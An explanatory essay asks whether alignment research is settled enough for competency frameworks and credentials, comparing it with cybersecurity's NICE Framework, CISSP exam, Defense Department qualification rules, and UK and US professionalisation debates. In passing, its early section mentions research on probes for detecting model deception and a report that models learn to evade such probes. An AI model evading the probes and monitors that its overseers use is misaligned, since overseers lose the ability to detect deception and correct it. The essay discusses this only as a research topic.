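# Whether alignment research can have competency frameworks and credentials like cybersecurity's

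## What competency frameworks, credentials and a preparadigmatic field are

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that their makers intend. Their work is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent AI systems from doing harm. Cybersecurity, an older field, has catalogues of what its workers do and exams that test whether people can do it. A funder or training programme may want a similar document describing what a competent alignment researcher knows and can do, and a way to certify those who meet it. Whether anyone can write that document depends on how much alignment researchers agree about their work and on what the document is for, since a course certificate needs far less agreement than a licence to practise.

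In the last quarter of 2025 MATS Research, which prepares people for work in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn which skills organisations were short of. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in technology, policy, law and other occupations, and who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Programmes can use such interviews to learn what employers and applicants need now. A framework or credential also requires a shared description that employers, teachers and candidates can all use, and that will stay accurate long enough to be worth writing.

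### What alignment researchers do

Much current alignment work consists of training models, testing them and examining their internals. For example, a researcher who wants to know when a language model is deceiving its user might train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether some property is present. She tests the probe on cases where she knows the answer, then on new ones, and then trains the model further to see whether the probe still works, which it may not. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul of nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, lists probes that models learn to evade and safety tests that use only a fraction of the computing power models have in deployment. People can learn and practise these techniques,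 but the techniques are not yet reliable.

Researchers in agent foundations work with definitions and proofs instead. They ask what it means mathematically for a system to have goals and act on them, or how an agent should reason about a world that contains that agent. Dovetail, a group in this area, frames many of its research problems as the search for a definition or as "deconfusion", which means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason with. A researcher might spend months producing a definition of "goal" and a theorem about it. Colleagues judge the definition by whether it covers the cases they care about and whether they can prove anything useful with it, because no single experiment will settle whether it is right.

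The probe builder needs programming, statistics and access to models, while the theorist needs mathematics and the ability to notice when concepts are not quite coherent. Both can still fit in an outline of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. A definition of "goal" might belong under purpose and a probe under verification. But these headings describe questions, and anyone drafting a competency framework has to list what people do to answer them.

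### Frameworks, certificates, certifications and licences

A competency framework is a structured list of the tasks, knowledge and skills that given jobs require. Cybersecurity has one, the *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)*, published by the US standards agency NIST. A task is a piece of work, and NIST (2025) defines knowledge and skills as what someone needs to know or be able to do to complete it. Employers can use a framework to write job advertisements and teachers can use it to plan courses, but it is not a test that people pass or fail.

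To write a competency framework, experienced people must be able to name a field's tasks and the knowledge and skills each one requires. This looks manageable for building probes. One task might be "test whether a probe still detects deception after further training", and the framework could list some statistics, some knowledge of how neural networks learn, and the ability to write training code. It is much harder to list what a person must know for a task like "find a satisfactory definition of agency", because nobody has yet completed it to general satisfaction.

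A credential is any formal evidence of competence, including university degrees, certificates, certifications and licences. People often use these terms loosely. The distinctions here follow *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 2013 report on whether and how to professionalise cybersecurity.

A certificate is evidence that someone took a course and passed an examination on its content. It generally lasts for life and the issuer cannot revoke it, although employers give it less weight as it ages, especially in a fast-moving field. A training programme with competent teachers could teach probing for six weeks, examine students on the material and give certificates to those who pass. Because the certificate is evidence about only that course, the programme would not need the consent of anyone in agent foundations, or even of other people who build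 probes.

A certification is evidence of competence in a particular job. An authorised or accredited body studies which factors predict success in the job and writes an examination that meets testing standards. Holders must renew the certification periodically, and the body can withdraw it for an ethical breach or gaps in knowledge. Certification presupposes that many people do recognisably the same job and that practitioners can agree on what to test.

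ISC2, the nonprofit behind the widely used CISSP certification in cybersecurity, is taking early steps toward a certification in AI security. In July 2026, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026), it planned to work with cybersecurity professionals over five months to settle the scope and intended audience. The certification would cover securing AI systems and managing the threats and risks that come with them, which is a different job from alignment research. ISC2 can also get advice from people in an established occupation. A body that set out to certify alignment researchers would first have to decide whether to study the work of people who build probes or that of theorists.

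A licence is government permission that a person must have to practise, generally for reasons of public safety or trust. The National Academies committee gave the example of a licensed civil engineer who approves a bridge design. Others assume the engineer can say with some certainty that the bridge will stand under stated conditions. The committee found no equivalent knowledge in software and security, and noted that cybersecurity workers face human adversaries. It concluded that it was probably too early to license them, at least broadly.

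The alignment equivalent of an engineer approving a bridge would be a licensed researcher vouching for how a model will behave under stated conditions. FAR.AI concluded from its Seoul meeting that reliability, including the ability to prove that a system is safe, remains the underserved part of the work. A government could still license alignment researchers, but the licence could not provide the same assurance as an engineer's signature.

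### Kuhn's account of paradigms

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, a term they take from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that most sciences begin with a period of competing schools. Before Newton, some writers on optics thought light was particles given off by material bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it by something the eye sent out. Because they had no shared beliefs to take for granted, each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Each was also fairly free to choose which observations to explain, and much of their writing was argument with other schools.

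Electricity in the early eighteenth century was in a similar state. Some experimenters treated attraction as fundamental and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, while others treated the two as equally fundamental. Another group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, which led several of them to try to bottle it. Their efforts produced the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge and which at least two investigators developed independently in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's theory could explain the jar, and Kuhn thought this did more than anything else to win over other experimenters. The theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

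Franklin's theory had become a paradigm, an achievement that a whole community accepts as the model for its further work. Kuhn held that a paradigm gains this status because it does better than its rivals on a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. It need not solve everything, and at the start it is largely a promise of later success. The accepted solution then suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and gives the community a standard for judging proposed solutions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. In the work that follows, which Kuhn called normal science, researchers stop arguing about foundations and turn to detailed problems. The field becomes narrower, and the profession ignores those who cling to an older view.

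Kuhn used "puzzle" to mean a problem that can test a person's skill because it is sure to have a solution and because rules limit what counts as one. He doubted that a cure for cancer or a lasting peace was a puzzle in this sense, since either might have no solution. An examiner who certifies competence needs puzzles, and a mature science has many at the ends of its textbook chapters. In a field with competing schools of thought, an examiner has to choose one before writing questions.

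Competency frameworks also face a difficulty that remains after a field matures. Kuhn thought that scientists learn their trade mostly from worked examples and only in small part from rules. A physics student learns what "force" and "mass" mean more by solving problems with them than from the textbook's definitions. Kuhn added that many successful scientists are little better than laymen at describing the established bases of their own field. Even a very good list of what physicists know would therefore leave out part of what makes a physicist competent. A field of competing schools has the further problem that its members do not agree on which examples to learn from.

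### What "preparadigmatic" claims about alignment

A field is preparadigmatic when its members lack agreed problems, methods and standards of good work. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* makes a slightly milder claim about alignment, that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. They have more common ground than the early writers on optics had, but their agreement is rather loose. Two researchers can agree that an AI system should not pursue goals its makers never intended, and still disagree over whether the next step is to build a better probe or to define "goal".

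Calling alignment research preparadigmatic means that researchers from different schools may disagree over whether the same result is progress. If that is right, examiners from different schools could also mark the same candidate differently. The term doesn't imply that the work is unscientific or that there is nothing to teach. Kuhn insisted that the rival schools in optics were doing science, and that Newton drew on concepts and techniques that all of them had helped to supply. A newcomer to alignment can learn to build a probe this month. People disagree about how well the description fits alignment today.

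In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn softened his contrast between fields with and without a paradigm. He wrote that competing schools have paradigms too, and that maturity brings a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles and guarantees that a clever practitioner will solve them. On this view, a single research agenda (a line of alignment work with its own problem statement, methods and assumptions) could have clear internal standards while the field as a whole had none. A certificate in one agenda's methods might then make sense long before a certification for alignment researchers in general.

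Kuhn observed that in the sciences, specialised journals, societies and a place in the curriculum had usually arrived together with a first shared paradigm. He did not extend this pattern to medicine, technology or law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. Alignment research is hard to place in either group, because much of its daily work looks like science, yet people want it done so that AI systems are safe to use. The lack of a paradigm is therefore a reason for caution about credentials, but it does not by itself rule them out.

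People who favour a framework or credential for alignment research hope it would help researchers build skill and give newcomers a visible path into the field. Others fear that a standard written now would make a single agenda the field's paradigm before it has earned that place, and would shut out talented people with unconventional training or careers.

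## How cybersecurity describes its jobs and certifies its workers

Organisations used to describe cybersecurity work differently, which made it hard for employers, colleges and job seekers to compare their descriptions. According to NIST, more than 20 US government departments and agencies worked with companies and academics on two early versions of a common description. NIST then published the NICE Framework in 2017 and revised it in 2020. Private organisations can choose whether to use it. Certification bodies such as ISC2 write exams, and large employers such as the US Defense Department decide which exams count for which jobs.

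### Task, knowledge and skill statements

The framework consists of short statements, each describing one task, skill or piece of knowledge. NIST defines a skill as the capacity to perform an observable action. A task statement, such as "Conduct interactive training exercises", starts with the activity and leaves out its purpose, because employers may want the same activity for different reasons.

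Knowledge statements can be as general as "Knowledge of cyberspace threats and vulnerabilities" or as specific as knowing where vendors and governments announce newly found weaknesses. Skills also vary in difficulty. A junior analyst has to recognise the alerts of an intrusion detection system, which monitors a network for signs of attack. A more experienced analyst may have to form a hypothesis about how an attacker got past that system, which is a small piece of research. A framework can still list this skill, because a colleague can watch the analyst do it and check the hypothesis against the network's records.

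One task usually requires several kinds of knowledge and skill, and many tasks can require the same knowledge. NIST therefore writes each statement once, gives it a number, and reuses it wherever it applies.

### From a work role to a job description

A work role is a group of tasks for which someone is responsible. NIST sorts the roles into five categories: oversight and governance, design and development, implementation and operation, protection and defence, and investigation. The newest role, in oversight and governance, is for people who manage cybersecurity risks in the supply chains of technology products. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) records that experts from NIST's supply-chain programme helped draft the role, and that it came with 35 new statements.

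A company that buys software from dozens of suppliers might make one person responsible for supply chain risk. One of her tasks could be "Develop cybersecurity supply chain risk management policy", which is statement T1623 in the catalogue. To write a sensible policy, she would need K0803, "Knowledge of supply chain risk management principles and practices". She would also need S0479, "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness", when the company considers a new vendor. NIST links each task in the new role to the knowledge and skills it requires, so if the company gives a task to someone else, it can see which requirements she may no longer have to meet.

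To write the job description, the company would start from the role's tasks and add others that its own business requires. NIST asks users who need different wording to write a new statement rather than alter an existing one, since two organisations could otherwise mean different things by the same statement number. The tasks become the duties in the advertisement, and the knowledge and skills become the requirements. The company then chooses how to assess candidates, perhaps by interview, a test or observation at work. In one of NIST's examples, an employer gives the candidate a computer and some time to analyse a data set on it.

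A work role is often narrower or broader than a job. Software engineers, coders and application developers may all fill the role of software developer, while a small firm might combine several roles in one position. The framework doesn't define proficiency levels, so an employer must decide whether it wants a beginner or someone experienced.

### Competency areas and AI security

NIST also groups knowledge and skill statements by subject into what it calls competency areas, which contain no tasks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists eleven areas, including cryptography, cloud security and asset management, in a tool that uses version 2.0.0 of the framework's components. NIST first published the areas in March 2024 with only titles, identifiers and descriptions, and has been adding the knowledge and skill statements since.

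NIST suggested in 2020 that an organisation could build a team around the kinds of competence a problem requires when it knows those but not the individual tasks. Alignment programmes may find this approach easier to imitate than work roles, though they would still need some agreement about which knowledge and skills help.

Artificial Intelligence Security is the area whose name comes closest to alignment. Under the older description, which CISA reproduces, a learner should be able to secure AI against cyberattacks, ensure that it is "adequately contained", and mitigate the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. Alignment researchers would recognise the worry about an AI system that itself has malicious intent. NIST has since dropped this wording. The new description, in *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the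 most benefit with the least risk. NIST published it in December 2025 with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements, 38 of them newly written.

Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, had explained the plan in June 2025 in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*. Cybersecurity workers would have to protect AI systems from attack and counter people who use AI maliciously. They would also use AI in their own work, for example to detect network anomalies, and some would advise their organisations on how AI affects strategy and staffing.

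Someone with these skills might stop an intruder from stealing a model or tampering with its training data. She would not need to know how to train the model to pursue the goals its makers intended, or how to find out whether the training had worked. A programme for alignment researchers could reuse some of the statements about how AI systems work, but it would need new descriptions of the central tasks.

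### Size and upkeep

The latest version of the catalogue, 2.2.0, dates from 28 April 2026. NIST counts 2,211 statements in it, up from 2,148 in December 2025. Of these, 962 are task statements, 693 are knowledge statements and 556 are skill statements.

Much of the upkeep is ordinary editing. NIST regularly merges duplicate statements and deletes ones that are too broad. It found, for example, that "Knowledge of change management processes" was in the catalogue twice under different numbers. Other changes require people who know the job. NIST revised the work role for cybercrime investigators with help from FBI staff, adding nine statements, rewording eleven and removing nine.

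NIST asked for public comment on that role and on the AI Security competency area on 2 June 2025 and released the final versions on 3 December, according to its *NICE Framework Latest Updates*. The last stage of revising one role and one competency area therefore took six months. Revision would have been more cumbersome before 2020, when the lists were part of the framework document itself. NIST now keeps them separately, so it can change a statement without reissuing the whole framework. Anyone drafting a framework for alignment would do well to keep its lists separate too, and to budget for staff to update them.

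### How the CISSP works

ISC2's Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certification is for people in mid-career. The American National Standards Institute notes in its profile of the certification that ISC2 did not design it as an entry-level credential.

ISC2 bases the CISSP exam on a job task analysis, a study of the tasks that people in the profession do. The *CISSP Certification Exam Outline* says that ISC2 repeats this study regularly and uses the results to update the exam. In such studies, a panel of experienced practitioners usually drafts a list of tasks, and a much larger group rates each task by how often they do it and how much it matters. The certification body groups the tasks into domains and gives more of the exam to the domains with higher ratings. Question writers work from the resulting outline. If a candidate complains that a topic is irrelevant to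 the job, the body can cite the practitioners' ratings.

The current outline has eight domains. Security and risk management has the greatest weight, at 16%. Security architecture and engineering, communication and network security, identity and access management, and security operations have 13% each. Security assessment and testing has 12%, and asset security and software development security have 10% each. Because the weights are so even, an expert in network security who knows little about anything else will probably fail.

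Candidates have three hours to answer 100 to 150 questions, many of them multiple choice. The exam is adaptive, so the computer picks later questions based on earlier answers and estimates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions she completes. She needs 700 out of 1,000 points to pass. Because candidates see different questions, the score is not simply the percentage they got right.

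A candidate who receives all 150 questions has an average of 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to choose the best response to a familiar kind of security problem, if experts agree on what the best response is. Such an exam would be a poor way to find out whether someone can design a new experiment or improve on a definition of "agency".

To become a CISSP, a person must pass the exam and have five years of full-time work, or the equivalent, in at least two of the eight domains. A relevant degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years. People who pass without enough experience become Associates of ISC2 and have six years to gain it. The experience requirement makes up for some of what a three-hour test leaves out, although five years in a job are only indirect evidence that someone did it well.

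The certification lasts three years. According to ANSI, holders must earn 120 continuing education credits to renew it, for example by taking courses or attending events on subjects in the eight domains. ISC2 can revoke the certification if a holder knowingly violates its code of ethics.

An outside body checks ISC2's certification process against ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. The CISSP was the first information security credential to meet it. Accreditation gives employers some assurance that ISC2 has a proper procedure for setting its exam and for granting and withdrawing certifications, but it is not evidence that certified people do better work than uncertified colleagues.

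Courses largely follow the exam. ISC2 publishes the exam outline, a study guide and practice tests, sells some of its own courses, and approves outside training providers. Teachers who want their students to pass will spend their time on the exam's eight domains, so ISC2 has considerable influence over what people in the field learn.

### How the Defense Department connects jobs, courses and exams

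ISC2 bases the CISSP on its own study of the profession, while NIST defines the NICE work roles in a separate catalogue, so holding a CISSP does not automatically qualify someone for any particular NICE role. Employers have to match certifications to work roles themselves. The US Department of Defense (DoD) does this on a very large scale. It has its own catalogue of work roles, similar to the NICE Framework, and several of its staff helped write NIST's 2020 revision of the framework.

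At a conference in November 2026, Mark Gorak, a senior official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department had 79 defined cybersecurity positions, up from 76 the year before. He put its cyber workforce at about 240,000 people and the shortage at 24,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

Until 2023, the Department of Defense (DoD) placed workers in a few broad categories and levels and required an approved certification for each. DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) now sets requirements by work role. Managers assign each position one to three work roles and set a level for each role: basic for people who need frequent guidance, intermediate for those who need it only periodically, and advanced for those who can guide others.

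The person in the position must then qualify in two steps. First she needs a foundational qualification, which can be an approved degree, training course or certification, or in limited cases experience. Then she must qualify on the job, normally with a period of supervised work. Civilian employees and service members have nine months from assignment to complete the first step and twelve to complete the second. If they miss a deadline and have no waiver, the department must take them off the work. Contractors must have the foundational qualification on the day they start. Once employees and service members have completed both steps, they must do at least 20 hours of professional development a year.

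Infosec Institute's *CISSP DoD 8140* lists two ways for a basic-level information systems security manager to complete the foundational step without an exam like the CISSP: either a bachelor's degree in a computing subject from a suitable institution or certain military courses. Someone could therefore manage security for part of the Department of Defense without sitting such an exam.

A certification needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 before DoD will add it to the list. Someone nominates it for a particular role and level, and independent reviewers compare its content with the role's core tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities. At least 70% must align, and a departmental board then votes. The reviewers leave out each role's "additional" tasks and knowledge because, according to DoD (2025), these have little or no effect on performance in the role.

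Matching certifications to work roles takes a lot of expert time. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of slides from the department's workforce office, reports that the office retired an AI tool in July 2025 and tried having people do the validation. Subject experts spent eight weeks on 21 cybersecurity certifications and 11 work roles. The office planned two phases of 15 weeks for 37 information technology certifications and 10 roles. By March 2026 the department recognised 61 certifications and 214 government training courses, and degrees from more than 3,500 institutions could count.

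In the current list, version 2.1, DoD assigns each option to a work role and level. The list took effect on 19 September 2025. *DoD 8140 Certification List* (CyberExperts Editorial Team, 2026) reports that version 2.1 was still in force in October 2026, that the old certification clause left the department's contracting rules on 1 February 2026, and that officials are updating contracts to name work roles instead.

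ISC2 stands to gain from the list. It claimed in *How Does US DoD 8140 Impact CISSPs* (2024) that the CISSP covered 44% of the department's approved work roles, though the figure may have changed since. Even for those roles, the CISSP is usually one of several ways to complete the first step.

Some of the alternatives are more hands-on than a multiple-choice exam. To earn one certificate from Hack The Box, a training company, candidates investigate simulated attacks. According to MeriTalk's *Hack The Box Training and Exercise Platform Earn DOD Approvals*, the Department of Defense approved the certificate for two kinds of analyst at the intermediate level and for incident responders at the advanced level. An incident responder can therefore start with a list of tasks, train on similar ones, take a test that resembles the work, and use the result toward qualifying for a specific job.

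The department is also moving toward practical tests in hiring. "I don't care about your education or your 30 years of experience," Gorak told his audience, Vincent reports. He wants to put candidates in a cyber range, a simulated network for exercises, and test them on everything their role requires, under a time limit and with help from AI. AI training will also be mandatory for all cybersecurity roles. A recruit who does well on the range would still have to meet the qualification rules after starting work.

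The department is also extending the rules to newer kinds of work, including data and AI roles such as an AI test and evaluation specialist and an AI risk and ethics specialist. Some of the testing may resemble how alignment researchers check a model's behaviour. According to Isnor, officials have until 15 February 2028 to settle the foundational qualifications for these roles, meaning which degrees, courses and certifications prepare someone for them.

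### Why the system needs many people in the same job

Gorak's figures average about 3,000 people for each of the department's defined positions. Some roles must be far smaller, but the department can generally find people who do a job and ask them what it involves. NIST could likewise ask the FBI for help with the cybercrime role because investigators were already doing the work. Describing existing jobs, as the framework does, is much easier than deciding what they ought to be.

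A certification body also needs enough practitioners to survey. If it surveys only a handful, the habits of one or two employers can determine what everyone else has to study. ISC2's experience requirement assumes that the work has existed in a similar form for at least five years. The Defense Department's reviewers could not apply their 70% rule to a role if people disagreed about its core tasks.

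In alignment research, an exam based on the average survey answers of probe builders and theorists would fit neither group. A certification body could survey only the probe builders, if enough of them work in similar ways and expect to be doing much the same work when the first certifications come up for renewal.

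## How to judge whether a field is ready for credentials

By 2012 cybersecurity had plenty of certifications, and the US government was considering whether to go further and make it a formal profession, like medicine or law. The Department of Homeland Security paid a committee of experts to study whether the field was ready, which of its jobs should be professionalised, and whether the federal government should lead the effort alone. The committee's report was the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013).

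The committee listed six things that professionalising an occupation can involve: exams, a course of study, supervised experience, continuing education, licences, and an enforced code of ethics. A field with all six will almost certainly count as a profession, but some professions lack one or two.

### What the committee heard and concluded

Diana Burley of George Washington University and Seymour Goodman of the Georgia Institute of Technology led the eight-member committee. It held workshops in Washington, San Francisco and San Antonio, and a smaller meeting with about 25 people from a federal scholarship programme. The workshop speakers included teachers, students, certification bodies, and employers ranging from intelligence agencies to entertainment companies. The committee said it heard almost every imaginable point of view and that speakers often contradicted each other.

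The committee relied mainly on this testimony and on earlier workforce reports. It left out practical tests because nobody had discussed them at the workshops. Its criteria therefore come from the judgement of well-informed people, not from comparing how well certified and uncertified people did the same work.

The National Research Council's committee found that cybersecurity was too broad and diverse to treat as a single profession. The field included IT support staff who handled some security alongside other duties, police investigators, managers and highly specialised engineers. Their occupations needed specialised knowledge, but the committee found that they had "not yet sufficiently crystallized into specific professions". It also found that technologies and threats were changing too quickly to risk the rigidity that usually comes with professional status.

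This left open whether some part of the field might be ready. The committee thought a single role was too narrow to professionalise, and a group of distinct occupations too broad to share one set of requirements. Anyone proposing a credential therefore has to name an occupation between the two and justify its boundaries.

### What this meant for the CISSP

Several workshop participants thought some certifications helped employers establish that an applicant had a minimum level of knowledge, and the National Academies committee gave the CISSP as the standard example. Small organisations with no security expert to do the hiring had the most to gain. The CISSP was about two decades old by then, and the Defense Department required it for some of its staff. The committee did not call for abolishing it or conclude that its exam was bad.

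Other participants knew highly qualified people without certifications and warned that requiring them would shrink the candidate pool. A few said they sometimes left certifications off their own résumés because some employers thought less of applicants who listed them.

The committee accepted the CISSP as evidence of basic knowledge and left employers free to require it. It rejected imposing professional requirements on everyone in cybersecurity and thought licences were premature. Where a measure seemed useful, the committee suggested that encouraging its adoption might work better than requiring it, at least while workers were scarce. So a certification can be popular and useful for twenty years in a field that is not yet ready to become a profession.

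### The committee's test

In the National Research Council's *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the report's last chapter, the committee set out what should be true of an occupation before anyone professionalises it. The occupation should have four characteristics:

- a stable body of knowledge, on which people can judge its members by a generally agreed standard
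- stable roles and responsibilities, with boundaries that separate it from other occupations
- well-defined career ladders, linked to the exams or other measures that people propose
- ethical standards that its members have agreed to meet

Stable knowledge can still grow. A network engineer's tools may change every year while the principles of how computers exchange data stay much the same, and an examiner can test those principles. An occupation is more ready for credentials the more of the four characteristics it has, but the committee set no minimum and did not rank them.

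Supporters of a credential should also have credible evidence of a deficiency in the workforce, such as poor skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy, or a lack of accountability. They should identify each deficiency separately and make a compelling case that the credential would fix it.

In *Would Cybersecurity Professionalization Help Address the Cybersecurity Crisis?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Burley and Goodman argued that the usual complaint of too few good cybersecurity workers was too vague to justify any particular measure. If people are letting their practical skills lapse, continuing education and practical tests might help. If the problem is unethical conduct, an authority may need the power to enforce standards. A knowledge exam would do little about either problem. They also pointed out that an occupation can be ready for professionalisation without needing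 it.

### Three trade-offs

Even a credential that addresses a real deficiency has costs, and the committee wanted people to weigh three of them.

The first is the effect on the supply of workers, which professionalisation can increase or reduce. The committee compared professionalisation to a magnet, because a recognised profession with a visible career path may attract people who would not otherwise have considered it. Medicine enlarged its primary care workforce by creating new roles, such as nurse practitioner. But professionalisation can also restrict who gets in. Burley and Goodman gave the example of an employer who demands a bachelor's degree for a junior technical job when a two-year degree and a practical exam would be enough.

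Professionalisation can drive out people who are already doing the work. For example, a hospital employee who has taken on some security duties may already have to meet the requirements of a healthcare profession. If she must also meet requirements for cybersecurity, she may give up the security work. The committee worried about this because many people had moved into cybersecurity from other jobs.

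A credential provides some information about a candidate, but employers who rely on it heavily may also miss better candidates without one. The committee thought this risk was particularly high in cybersecurity, where some of the most effective people had taught themselves. Employers with little expertise of their own have the most use for credentials but are the least able to tell when one is misleading.

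The third drawback comes from writing a standard down. Agreeing on a standard takes time, so its content may be out of date by the time people use it, which the committee called obsolescence. A standard can also cause ossification by discouraging people from developing knowledge and skill beyond it, for example because they stop learning once they have passed the exam. The committee suggested testing fundamental concepts, dividing the field into narrow specialties, updating the content faster, and requiring people to recertify.

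These remedies have drawbacks too. A narrow specialty has fewer practitioners for a certification body to survey, and an exam on fundamentals may be a weaker measure of whether someone can do the job as it is today. The committee gave no formula for weighing these considerations, so two careful people could answer all its questions and reach opposite conclusions.

### Why digital forensics was the exception

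The committee found a compelling and widely accepted argument for professionalisation in only one case, that of digital forensics examiners whose results go before a court. These examiners recover and analyse evidence from computers and phones. Law and procedure define much of their work, and the expertise is fairly narrow. Certification was the obvious mechanism, with periodic recertification as accepted techniques changed.

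Credentials are also useful to courts. A judge or juror usually cannot check how an examiner recovered a deleted file, but can ask about her qualifications. Even so, two government organisations at one workshop had opposite policies on certification. One wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would find them more credible. The other discouraged certification because a capable examiner might fail an exam, and a lawyer could then use the failure to attack her testimony.

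### The case for moving sooner

A year later, the Pell Center at Salve Regina University in Rhode Island published a reply, *Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (Spidalieri and Kern, 2014). It called for a national professional association modelled on the American Medical Association, with a member association for each specialty. Each specialty would have its own body of knowledge, training requirements and certification or licence, and an apprenticeship where useful.

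They responded to what they saw as the committee's three objections. The first was that cybersecurity changes too fast. They replied that particular attacks change quickly but the underlying principles last much longer, and that doctors also have to keep up with new knowledge. Another objection was that the field was too diverse, and they replied that medicine is at least as varied. The NICE Framework then had 31 specialty areas, while American medical boards offered 24 general certificates and 125 in subspecialties.

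The third objection was that professionalisation would keep people out. Spidalieri and Kern agreed, and called this "the whole point of professionalization". They thought some security jobs carry so much risk that it is worth having fewer people in them to keep out the unqualified.

Both sides wanted to treat specialties separately and to examine people on lasting principles. Spidalieri and Kern called the committee's main conclusion "a fair statement" and accepted that certifying people in outdated methods could do harm. But the two sides disagreed over what to do about specialties that were not yet ready. The committee would have waited for stable roles and evidence of a deficiency. Spidalieri and Kern thought a national association would help specialties mature, and that delay would make it harder to bring the many competing certifications under one scheme.

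Spidalieri and Kern's point about delay is good, because a certification body whose business depends on its exam has little reason to give it up. They were less convincing about the deficiency. They cited a Verizon estimate that simple, inexpensive measures could have prevented 97% of reported breaches, but also wrote that security problems often begin with ordinary users who lack training. Stricter exams for specialists would not necessarily change what those users do. They also complained that most existing certifications tested whether people could document compliance with policy, not whether they could reduce risk. That is a reason to write better exams, but also to doubt that more certification alone would improve security.

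### The UK's chartered titles

Britain has since tried something between the two proposals. The UK Cyber Security Council opened in 2021 and received a royal charter the next year. It awards professional titles in separate specialisms, much as Spidalieri and Kern wanted, but people can work in cybersecurity without one, which is closer to the committee's advice.

Ministers had considered going further, and in early 2022 they asked the public whether the law should restrict the use of job titles to people who met the Council's standards. The UK government's *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) records 680 responses, 86% of them from individuals. Of those who answered the question, 60% opposed making people meet the standards before they could use a particular title, and 67% disagreed that legal control of titles would not significantly worsen the skills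 shortage. Organisations were more supportive than individuals, and split evenly on whether titles should depend on the standards. Respondents chose to take part, and many of the individuals would themselves have had to meet the standards, so the figures are better evidence of resistance to regulation than of its likely effects.

The government decided not to regulate for now, but reserved the right to reconsider if too few people adopted the standards. ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?* reports that the Council began offering chartered status in late 2023. It now has four levels of title: associate, practitioner, principal and chartered. The associate title, for people ready for a first job, opened to general applications in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Security Council Launches Associate Cyber Security Profession* reports that holders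 must complete 75 hours of professional development over three years, and that self-directed study and experience from another career can count towards qualifying.

Growth has been slower than the government planned. It expected standards for 16 specialisms by 2025, but Henneker, the Council's chief operating officer, counts eight in *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap*. She also reports that the register reached 1,000 people by the end of 2025. The security company Socura (2026) estimates from official survey data that the UK has 83,700 cybersecurity professionals, so a little over 1% of them would be on the register.

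Government money pays for much of the scheme. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) shows income of about £1.5 million, mostly from a government grant, and about £223,000 from professional titles. The Council added 386 people to the register that year, and two public funds helped 306 people pay for registration. The trustees warned that the Council might struggle to continue if its commercial income did not grow as forecast.

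The Council has not yet shown that the titles improve anyone's work, and its plans for 2025–26 included finding out what value and impact they had. The chartered title is only about three years old, so it is too early to call the titles a failure.

The titles are voluntary, but the Council wants registration to be compulsory for all cybersecurity professionals, and says it will look for opportunities for legislation. In January 2026 The Cyber Scheme (2026) asked Parliament to add references to the titles to a cybersecurity bill. The Cyber Scheme is one of the bodies that assess candidates for the titles, so it would probably gain business from the change. Someone who supports a voluntary credential should therefore consider whether they would still support it if it became compulsory.

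Ghana has made cybersecurity accreditation mandatory. In October 2026, Singapore announced common standards for cybersecurity roles and a two-year voluntary accreditation pilot starting in the second quarter of 2027. Employers had found it hard to judge people's abilities from the many existing certifications. A Singaporean minister said the aim was not to add "another layer of certificates", according to The Business Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve*.

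### Software engineering: an exam with few candidates

Software engineers had argued about licences for decades before the committee met. Texas became the first US state to license them in 1998, and the two main professional societies disagreed about whether other states should follow. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed licensing, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was more receptive.

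At first, an experienced software engineer in Texas could get a licence without an exam. The state ended this option in 2006, although no exam in software engineering existed. For the next several years, applicants had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES is the council that runs the US licensing exams.

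NSPE, the Texas licensing board and two IEEE bodies worked together to create the missing software engineering exam. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten licensing boards wrote letters of support. NCEES then planned a study much like the job task analysis behind the CISSP, and candidates first took the exam in 2013.

By NCEES's count, only 81 candidates took the software exam in its first five annual sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam had 317. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after April 2019.

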